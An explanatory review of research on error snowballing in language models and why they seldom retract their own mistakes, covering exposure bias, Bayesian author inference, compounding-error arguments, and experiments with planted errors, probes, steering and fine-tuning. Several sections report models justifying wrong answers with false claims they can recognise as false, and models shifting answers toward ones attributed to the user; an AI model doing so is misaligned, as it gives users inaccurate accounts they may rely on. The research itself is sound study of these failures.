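In single-pass generation, a wrong date in the second paragraph is still in the prefix when the model writes the third. Error snowballing occurs when such a mistake makes later errors more likely.

One early error could lead to further errors for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The model may have had little training on continuing text that contains such an error. It may treat the error as evidence that the author is error-prone, and so predict more errors. Or it may add false statements because they are consistent with the one it has already made.

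### Practice only on other people's text

Under teacher forcing, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, including their mistakes. But people make different mistakes from models. A biographer who doesn't know someone's birth date will usually look it up or leave it out, whereas a model may sample a plausible one. Training texts therefore seldom contain a random date stated as fact, so training does little to improve the predictions that follow one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits the formal statement of this problem, known as exposure bias, to Bengio and colleagues in 2015.

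We cannot tell what a model will do with unfamiliar text just from its lack of practice. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a text can become unlike the training data and still be coherent and true. If exposure bias were the only problem, we might also expect it to shrink as models get better at handling unfamiliar text.

### An error as evidence about the author

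Even a perfect predictor of human text would assign a higher probability to errors after text that contains one. Suppose 10 percent of authors are careless and get 20 percent of their claims wrong, while the rest are careful and get 1 percent wrong. The chance that an author's first claim is wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9 percent. Careless authors account for 2 of the 2.9 points, so if the first claim is wrong, the chance that its author is careless is 2/2.9, or 69 percent. The chance that the author's next claim is also wrong is then 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.01, or about 14 percent.

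| Claims so far | Chance that the author is careless | Expected error rate for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.9% |
| One wrong | 69% | 14% |
| Two wrong | 98% | 20% |
| One wrong, ten right | 21% | 5% |

The next error can be about something else entirely. After a wrong date, the predictor also expects more misspelt names.

This inference is correct when people wrote the text. It also does no harm when a program samples from a perfect predictor, because the errors then cluster as they do in human writing and the error rate still averages 2.9 percent. It does harm when an error comes from the model's own limitations, such as a fact it hasn't learned. The model then predicts the next claim as if a person had made that error, and so makes further errors that it could have avoided.

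*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a model that treats its own output as evidence. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was in it, but the records leave out what the expert knew. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random because it has no information about where the prize is. It then still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

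The mistake is to condition on the choice as if the expert had made it:

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an intervention, a choice made without the expert's knowledge, so it is not evidence of where the prize is. An ordinary base model does not distinguish interventions from the expert's own choices, because the tokens it generates enter the prefix in the same way as tokens from any other source.

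An early guess does not matter in a made-up story, because a model that writes that the hero opens box 1 can also write that the prize is inside. It can lead to further errors when the text is about something the model cannot decide. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A person who wrote that name would probably have seen it on the paper, so the model goes on as if Maxwell were the author.

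Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to an author's skill. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and any other sequence loses. A model trained on random players and asked to play like a winner starts with a heart two times out of three. Most random players who start with a diamond play a heart later and lose, and the model chooses its first card as if it would too, although it would actually play two more diamonds. A model might similarly avoid starting an argument that only a careful author could finish.

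A larger model trained on the same data would still have both problems, because neither comes from poor prediction. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly training a model on its own actions reduces both, and they confirm this in simple games. Post-training often includes this kind of training.

A model may also continue the text as if it came from an author who would plausibly have written the error. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* gives an example from janus's experiments with GPT-3, in which the model has a character in a Victorian story take out a cell phone. A human author would have had a reason to include the phone, so the model continues as if the scene were a dream or a simulation, and the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world. GPT-3 also sometimes repeated the same words many times. In one case it then wrote that the essay was about how to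 use GPT-2, its predecessor, presumably because web pages with this kind of repetition are often about language models.

### Keeping to a claim already made

Some errors occur because they support an earlier one. GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not a prime number. A reader would then expect to see its factors, and GPT-4 gave 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When researchers asked it separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

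Even a careful author who believed that the number wasn't prime would name its factors. Finished text also reinforces the habit of building on errors, because authors usually remove the errors they notice and build on the ones they miss.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, an early test of this effect, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any senator from a given US state had attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. ChatGPT answered 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17 percent, and both always justified their wrong answers.

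Zhang and colleagues then took the false claims from these justifications and asked the same model about each one in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The models had therefore written many claims that they could identify as false when checked separately. For the prime numbers, however, the correct answer to every check was "no", so a model that tended to answer "no" regardless of the question would also have scored well.

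The first error came partly from the order in which people write. People often state an answer before explaining it, but they have usually worked it out beforehand. A model that copies this order has to produce the answer in a single pass through its layers, which Zhang and colleagues argue is not enough for problems like these. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models got every senator question right, at most 10 percent of the prime numbers wrong and at most 30 percent of the flights wrong. But about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers included a claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately. Both models are now obsolete, but the study's comparison between what a model writes and what it can identify as false remains useful.

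### Whether long texts are bound to fail

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has used the build-up of errors to argue against this way of generating text altogether. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible texts as a tree in which only some branches are correct answers. If each token has a probability e of leaving those branches, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

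P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of being an error, a 500-token answer has a 0.7 percent chance of containing no errors. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The calculation is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, as stated in another version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that e must be the same at every token and that the model must be unable to recover from an error.

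The share of texts without errors depends heavily on whether errors are independent. In the example, careful and careless authors together get an average of 2.9 percent of claims wrong. If each claim independently had that chance of being wrong, only 5 percent of texts with 100 claims would be free of errors. In the example, 33 percent are, nearly all of them by careful authors. A text with one error and a text with fifty both count as wrong, so for a given average error rate, more texts are free of errors when the errors cluster.

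Arbuzov and colleagues question the constant error rate. They distinguish key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the many tokens that grammar and the surrounding text make easy to predict. If a text has k key tokens with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, then:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 45 of a text's 500 tokens are key tokens, and that the model gets 2 percent of those wrong and never gets the others wrong. The whole text is then correct about 40 percent of the time. A uniform error rate of 0.18 percent would give almost the same result, so using two rates is not inherently more optimistic. The two formulas can give different results for longer texts, depending on how the number of key tokens grows with length.

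| Key tokens in a text of 5,000 tokens | Chance that the whole text is correct |
|---|---|
| 450, the same share as before | 0.01% |
| 142, growing with the square root of length | 6% |
| 45, no more than in the short text | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of critical decisions, k, to grow slowly or level off, because even a book-length argument requires a limited number of them. But the main measurement they cite is a share, about 9 percent of tokens in natural text. If that share stayed constant as texts got longer, k would grow in proportion to length and the decay would be exponential again. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

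Allowing for recovery changes the calculation more. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a text can go off track and come back. If a text on track has a 1 percent chance of going off at each step, and a text off track has a 10 percent chance of returning, it will be on track about 91 percent of the time in the long run. Miranda has described the test but not reported any results. This kind of recovery is enough for a reasoning trace, which only has to end with the right answer, but it helps less in an essay, where the reader also sees the wrong part.

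A system can also check each step before it builds on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how reliable this is. Suppose a task has N steps and the system may try each one up to R times. If a check rejects an attempt with probability ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability α, the chance of completing every step correctly is at least:

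[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

In one hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, and the system may try each step up to 12 times. If only 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong, the system succeeds more than 95 percent of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1 in 100 is wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls to about 36 percent, and allowing more attempts would hardly raise it. Retrying removes the errors that the check catches, but LeCun's formula still applies to the ones it misses.

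The formula also gives grounds for optimism, because a small improvement in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the limit is 69 steps, and with 0.1 percent it is 693. LeCun has kept to his wider criticism. In a January interview summarised by NYU (2026), he warned that the industry's emphasis on large language models was leading to a dead end.

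### Changing the errors in a model's history

The formula does not describe what happens after the first error. Researchers study that by changing the text a model has supposedly written so far and seeing how well the model continues it.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up that word's number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But without a reasoning trace, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs.

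The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on. This could happen because the history was longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen error rate. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

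Larger models did better over many turns. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse as the error rate in the history rose. We should expect this if models infer what kind of author wrote the text they are continuing, because a better predictor would also infer this better. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model drifts toward a personality that makes errors.

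Consistency with an earlier claim can't easily explain the result. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a wrong total at turn 50 is no reason to add the wrong number at turn 51. But the experiment does not show whether the model errs because it infers something about the author from the earlier errors or because it lacks practice with histories that contain errors.

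Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) also separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of length in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. One of their tasks is to translate a DNA sequence into its complement, replacing each A with T, each C with G, and vice versa. Each letter of the answer depends on only one letter of the input. They corrupted or repaired letters that a model had already written, left the prompt unchanged, and had the model rewrite a later letter.

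Corrupting earlier letters made a later letter less likely to be correct. Repairing earlier errors had the opposite effect, but a smaller one. The share of errors in the whole answer so far had about twice as much effect as the share in the last ten letters, as we would expect if the model were estimating the author's general reliability. Another possible explanation is that the model keeps its place in the input by comparing it with its own output, and wrong letters could make it lose its place.

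Length had a separate effect that soon levelled off, and 95 percent of the eventual drop occurred within roughly the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues estimated this effect statistically, without varying the length, and tested only this task.

An error can also persist without making the rest of the output worse. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3 8B process a ledger of 400 records without a reasoning trace. For each record, the model wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers. It never got the count wrong in 8,000 undisturbed steps. When Serval raised one count in the model's history by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

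In another condition, Serval put irrelevant text before each record. The count went wrong in every run, and on one of the two machines 63 percent of all lines had a wrong count. The error rate for the codes and sums was 0.58 percent, compared with 0.77 percent in the undisturbed runs, a difference that could be due to chance. If any error made the model continue the text as a careless author would, the sums should have had more errors too. However, a count that is 10 too high but still rises by one each time may not look careless.

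The effect of an earlier claim is clearer when a model answers the same question again. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro problems about geometric shapes, with a wrong answer already in the conversation. Accuracy fell by an average of 37 percent when that answer appeared to be the model's own, and by 39 percent when the user suggested it.

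They also tested seven small open models on difficult multiple-choice science questions, using wrong answers chosen at random. When the history repeated the same wrong answer ten times, at least 75 percent of each model's mistakes were that answer. With three wrong options per question, a random mistake would match it a third of the time. A model's accuracy on a question without the planted answer poorly predicted whether it would repeat that answer when it was planted.

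The effect also appears when neither answer is an error. Nam and colleagues asked the three large models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track employees. The models departed from their usual answer less than 5 percent of the time. This rose to 28 percent when the conversation attributed the opposite answer to the model, and to 18 percent when it attributed that answer to the user. Since the earlier answer is not a mistake, it isn't evidence of carelessness, so the model is probably staying consistent with it or simply copying it.

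### How reasoning models fare

Reasoning models avoided self-conditioning in the running-total task. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning traces were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were wrong or all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may have made the models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. Another possible explanation they give is that the software removes the traces from the history after each turn, so the model works out each new step afresh. The traces the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

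Some evidence supports the second explanation. Removing the earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without traces. Asking those models to check their answers or reason step by step did not completely solve the problem. Developers can therefore reduce snowballing by giving the model less of its earlier output, at least when it doesn't need that output for the next step.

Reasoning models can also complete far more steps before an error spoils the result. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models could add no more than six when they had to answer directly. With reasoning traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If every error were independent and permanent, as LeCun's formula assumes, GPT-5 could have made only about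 one error per 10,000 steps to score that well. It may have made more and corrected them in its trace.

But a reasoning trace does not always prevent an earlier answer from making a model less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became less accurate in the geometry experiment, although it could use up to 2,048 tokens for its trace. The limit may have been too low, or an earlier answer to the same question may affect a model more than mistakes in previous steps do. Both may affect newer models less.

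Reasoning also makes a model's own confidence less useful for finding the errors that remain. Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants of the same design and size on six tasks with long answers. The reasoning models got more of each answer right, but the probabilities they gave to their own output were a less reliable guide to which parts were correct. A program that looked for low confidence would therefore be more likely to miss an error before the model built on it.

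## Why models seldom retract what they have written

A retraction is an explicit statement in a text that something earlier in it was wrong. Some editing models can delete a mistake, but ordinary language models can repair one only by retracting it. They seldom do this, even for mistakes they can identify when a user asks about them separately.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, suggest that this comes from how people revise. Writers delete the mistakes they notice, so a model sees few corrections in its training text and seldom learns to make them. (In the earlier illustration, which used made-up numbers, a correction followed only 8 percent of the errors in finished texts.)

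Two other possible causes are that the example answers in post-training contain few corrections and that a model cannot detect its own mistakes.

### Training on mistakes and their corrections

Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic word problems generated by a program, so that they could control every mistake in the training text. Each problem lists quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio, and asks for one of them. A solution works out one quantity per sentence. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7 and no calculation is hard. The difficulty is in choosing the order, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

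The first models trained only on correct solutions. Ye and colleagues examined them with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Right after the model named a quantity, the probe classified with 99 percent accuracy whether the solution so far contained everything needed to compute it. That figure covers all the quantities the model might name, most of which are easy to classify. When the model had made a mistake, the probe detected it only about 60 percent of the time. The model's internal activity therefore often reflected the mistake, but the model continued because it had never trained on a solution that retracted a step.

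Ye and colleagues then tried to use this signal. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, a program went back to the end of the previous sentence and had the model try again, up to 10 times per solution. The problems in training had at most 15 operations. On problems with 23, accuracy rose only from 78 to 80 percent. A perfect detector helped much more, but the probe missed too many mistakes, and a second attempt could also be wrong.

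Training on retry data, in which a correction immediately follows each wrong step, worked better. The program that wrote the solutions had a fixed probability, the retry rate, of naming a wrong quantity at the start of each step. When it did, it added a marker meaning "go back" and continued with a correct step. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with a higher retry rate trained on fewer problems. The table gives their accuracy on problems with 23 operations, in two formats.

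| Retry rate | Accuracy, question after the facts | Accuracy, question before the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct solutions only) | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 40% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 94.5% |

These models seldom copied the mistakes, unlike the model in the number-puzzle experiment described earlier. With a retry rate of 20 percent, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and with 50 percent they went back two to four times. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step can still be the most likely one even at the highest rate. If there are two correct steps and eight wrong ones, each correct step has a 25 percent chance and each wrong one about 6 percent, so a program that favours likely tokens will usually choose a correct step. People's mistakes are less evenly spread, because many people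 make the same ones, so a model might copy more of the mistakes in real drafts.

Artificial mistakes could also improve accuracy. In another version, the program named a quantity that belonged later in the same solution, then went back. At a retry rate of 10 percent, average accuracy across all the tests was 95.5 percent, compared with 94.9 percent for genuine mistakes at the same rate and 91.8 percent for correct solutions only. At a retry rate of 50 percent, accuracy with the artificial mistakes fell to 74.6 percent.

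The timing of the retry data mattered more. Ye and colleagues took models that had trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned them on retry data with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. With a retry rate of 20 percent, average accuracy was between 85.2 and 92.9 percent, depending on the settings, so most of the models gained little or got worse. Models that had trained on such data from the start reached 96.2 percent. Retraining all the weights also worked, but it took as much training as starting again. Ye and colleagues conclude that a finished model can easily learn to detect mistakes, but that correcting them is a different skill from solving the problem correctly the first time.

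The experiment shows what happens when the training text contains no corrections, but it does not measure how common corrections are on the web. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a language model to look for backtracking (abandoning an approach) and explicit checking in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. Both were infrequent, which supports the first half of the hypothesis, at least for mathematics.

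### Wrong answers that models could recognise

Ordinary assistants have seen some corrections in training, so their behaviour could differ from that of Ye and colleagues' models. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested three such assistants, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked, for example, for a politician born in New York City, and a model might answer "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. They then asked the same model in a separate session where Clinton was born, and kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies to such questions contradicted it. Finally, they put the answer back in the model's own turn and let the model continue.

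A model was counted as retracting an answer if it immediately acknowledged that the answer was wrong, whether or not it then gave a better one. On questions like the one about New York, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 percent of its wrong answers, OLMo 2 7B 13 percent and Qwen2.5 7B 11 percent. A second set of questions asked for the child of a celebrity's little-known parent, and there the models retracted 15, 1.5 and 3 percent of their wrong answers, respectively. The models seldom retracted correct answers. Depending on the model and the questions, between 77 and 99 percent of the answers they retracted were wrong.

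To find out why models retracted so few answers, Yang and Jia trained probes on other questions to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They call the probe's reading the model's internal belief. On the answers in their own test, the readings predicted correctness poorly but were much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, its internal activity at that moment usually resembled its activity after a correct one, even though it could give the contradicting fact when asked directly.

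Yang and Jia then showed that the reading is a cause of retraction as well as a sign of it. They changed the reading by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at the last token of the answer, a technique known as steering. Steering toward "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 percent of all answers, including correct ones, while steering toward "correct" made them retract almost none.

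We would expect this from a model trained on finished text, where the words after an error usually come from an author who believes it. But Yang and Jia did not trace the internal belief back to the training data, and the result could have other causes. For example, a model may be able to recall where Clinton was born when a question names her, but not while it is searching for someone born in New York.

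In the arithmetic problems, the internal activity often did register a mistake, and the model carried on anyway. This result also seems to conflict with that one, but the arithmetic probe detects whether a particular calculation is possible yet, while the other probe detects whether an answer looks true. The arithmetic models had also never seen a correction, so they had not learned to use the signal.

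Models sometimes fail to retract a wrong answer simply because they stop writing. On the first set of questions, Llama ended its sentence or its whole answer right after the name 74 percent of the time. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, it retracted 57 percent of its wrong answers instead of 26 percent. Adding "is" made no difference on the celebrity questions.

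Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and Jia trained Llama to say after each answer whether it was correct. It then retracted 85 percent of its wrong answers on the first set and 90 percent on the second, though more of its retractions on the first set were mistaken than before. The original probes also predicted more accurately whether an answer was correct, so the training had changed more than the model's wording. The test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, so it isn't clear how far the improvement would extend to other kinds.

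### The same mistake in the user's turn and the model's own

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it fails to detect it, or despite detecting it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by putting the same mistake either in the user's message, which the model answers, or at the end of text presented as the model's own, which it continues. If the user's message gives the answer to 1 + 1 as 3, a model may explain at length that the answer is 2, but if the 3 is in the model's own turn, it may stop without correcting it.

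Tsui measures the gap between the two conditions as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with it in the user's turn)

A value of 0 means that the model corrects both equally well, and a value of 1 means that it never corrects mistakes in its own turn. The average for 14 models without reasoning traces was 0.645. The table shows how often these models reached the right answer on three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with one planted mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from solutions that models had actually written.

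| Where the mistake was | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's turn, followed by "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| Model's turn, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without further training. The models could therefore correct many of the mistakes but did not do so unprompted. Some of the improvement may come just from making the model continue, as "is" did for Yang and Jia, but "Wait" worked better than the other two words on all three sets.

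Tsui acknowledges that moving a mistake to the user's turn changes who appears to have written it but also gives the model a fresh turn in which to reply, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to authorship. Steering the model's internal activity gives some further evidence. Tsui calculated the average difference in this activity between the two conditions and used it to shift Llama 3.1 8B toward its state when the user has made the mistake. Its accuracy on the school problems rose from 2 percent to as much as 31 percent, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the model in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

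Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. He counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections. In five collections of ordinary assistant answers, the median example contained none of these words, and at least 95 percent contained no more than one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Part of the difference arises because traces are far longer than ordinary answers, and words like "But" often have nothing to do with a correction.

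These results come from mistakes that Tsui planted in the text, but models find it harder to recognise their own. Tsui took errors that three small assistants had made and left uncorrected, mostly in mathematics, and showed each assistant its own errors as if a user had written them. The assistants corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent, depending on the model and the collection. Without the two hardest sets of competition problems, they corrected between 10.5 and 12.5 percent of the errors in mathematics. Tsui treats the lower range as a minimum for the share of errors a model knew enough to correct, because a model may also fail to use what it knows when the error appears in a user's message.

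The gap between the two turns is therefore real, but it may explain only a minority of the errors left in these small models' answers. Yang and Jia avoided this problem by choosing only errors that the model could recognise, so their low retraction rates do not apply to errors in general either.

### Why light fine-tuning worked in one study and failed in the other

Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and the blind spot fell by 76 percent. Ye and colleagues had used the same method on far more data but failed to teach their models to correct mistakes.

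The 76 percent figure somewhat overstates the improvement. On the trivial questions and school problems, the fine-tuned model had also become worse at correcting mistakes in the user's turn, and that alone narrows the gap between the two turns. If accuracy in the user's turn had stayed the same, the blind spot on school problems would have fallen from 97 to 44 percent, not to 35. Accuracy in the model's own turn still rose a lot, from 14 to 62 percent on the trivial questions, from 2 to 36 percent on school problems and from 2 to 23 percent on the harder ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the traces were about mathematics, so Llama can't have learned the corrections themselves from them.

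The two studies also measured different things. Ye and colleagues counted correct solutions to problems harder than those in training, so their models had to notice their own mistakes and find another way to continue. Tsui planted mistakes that Llama could often correct when they came from a user. A small change to the weights might be enough to make a model use a skill it already has, but not to create the skill.

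The studies' findings would be compatible if Llama had learned to correct mistakes before Tsui fine-tuned it. Ye and colleagues' models could not have learned this beforehand, because they had trained only on error-free text. Llama had trained on a large amount of ordinary text, including arguments, interviews and forum threads, and had then been through post-training. Tests on base models can show how much of the skill comes from pretraining.

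### Correction in base models

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 versions of the OLMo 2 base models, saved at different points in training. The researchers gave each version a chain of reasoning that contained a deliberate error, added "Wait," and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. One early version of the 7-billion-parameter model continued with "we forgot the cow!" and gave the answer as 8. Across six sets of problems, the models recovered from at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of model version and problem set.

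The standard of at least one recovery is low, but accuracy also rose steadily with more training. To find out what "Wait," contributed, the researchers ran one set of school mathematics problems without it and again with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," alone matched a mixture of the other two:

accuracy = e × a + (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of outputs that explicitly point out the error, a is the accuracy when the prompt includes an admission of the error, and b is the accuracy when no words are added and the model doesn't mention the error. During training, e rose. Models that pointed out the error did about as well as models given the admission in the prompt, so much of the benefit came from recognising that there was an error.

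The models did worse on their own errors than on planted ones, though in 154 of the 240 combinations they recovered from at least one of their own. The comparison is unfair, because the researchers used only questions that every version of the same size had answered wrongly. Still, the researchers were surprised by how much explicit correction they found in models trained on ordinary web text.

They did not identify which documents taught it. Forum threads are a plausible source, but people in them mostly correct each other's mistakes rather than their own. A model that learned from them would learn to correct another speaker more readily than itself, which is what Tsui found in assistants. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, for example by removing forum pages from the training data.

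Other base models also sometimes reconsider what they have written. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that Qwen2.5 1.5B reconsidered its own reasoning in only 0.6 percent of cases. When they gave it the text that a related reasoning model had written just before the word "wait", it reconsidered in 18.6 percent of cases, while the reasoning model did so nearly every time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" when it answered 500 mathematics questions, before it became the reasoning model R1-Zero.

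Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the assistant that Tsui fine-tuned, with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They derived a steering direction from the base model's activations about ten tokens before a reversal in such a trace. Steering in this direction made the reasoning model backtrack more often, but did not make the base model backtrack. So the base model already had an internal signal that fine-tuning could connect to a new behaviour, which may be why so few examples were enough. The evidence is from a single model, and the signal is only part of the mechanism, since it was often present without backtracking.

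Base models differ in how often they check their work and backtrack. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 3B with Llama 3.2 3B on the number puzzle CountDown. Qwen already did both before reinforcement learning, while Llama hardly did either. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent. Llama matched Qwen if it was first trained on examples of backtracking and checking, even when all the examples ended in wrong answers. Further training on mathematical web text, filtered to contain more of these behaviours, had the same effect. The web therefore contains usable examples of people correcting themselves, but too few for every model to learn the habit from an ordinary sample.

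### What reasoning training changed

DeepSeek's report on R1 described a model that learned to reconsider its steps during reinforcement learning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked at what point in training models start to use the word "wait", the most visible sign of this reconsidering. The table shows how many models used it at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens after different kinds of training.

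| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning directly on a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row still improved at mathematics by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, answered 91 percent of the test problems correctly and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openings such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace "wait".

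Counting such words misses some corrections, because a model can learn to abandon a wrong step without learning to retract it in words. Early in reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it often tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without saying that the earlier ones had failed.

Models can also write "wait" when there is nothing to correct. Kou and colleagues gave versions of Olmo 3 correct steps and the same steps with an arithmetic error, then checked whether the model soon wrote "wait" or a similar word. After reinforcement learning, these words were a better sign of an error, but the model also wrote them more often after correct steps. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* likewise finds that R1-Zero reconsiders more often than its base model, but that its answers are not necessarily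 more accurate when it does.

The published stages of Olmo 3's training also allow a rough comparison between web text and reasoning traces. After the first and longest stage, the model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After the next stage, which included reasoning traces, it wrote the word 4.03 times, about 100 times as often. The stages differ in other ways, and Kou and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the traces. But the timing fits their other results and supports the view of Ye and colleagues that ordinary text contains too few corrections for models to make them regularly.

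It is less certain how much ordinary post-training contributes. Tsui's experiment shows that adding corrections to the post-training examples makes a model correct itself more often. It doesn't show that leaving them out made the model stop, because the model may seldom have corrected itself before post-training. Slight evidence that post-training can reduce self-correction comes from OLMo 2 7B, whose base model wrote "wait" 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, while the models that developers made from it never did. A better test would give the same errors to a base model and to two versions of an ordinary assistant built from it, one with corrections in its post-training examples and one without.

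On present evidence, edited web text is probably the main reason that base models seldom retract anything, and ordinary post-training examples keep retractions rare or make them rarer. Neither explains why models leave errors they can't detect, which may be most of the errors left in their answers. No study has directly measured how much each factor contributes.

Reasoning training has changed how often models correct their own mistakes more than it has changed their ability to do so. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models corrected mistakes in their own turn about as well as mistakes in the user's turn. Qwen3 14B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights. It recovered from 12 percent of the mistakes in its own turn without a trace and 84 percent with one. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without a trace from 12 to 87 percent.

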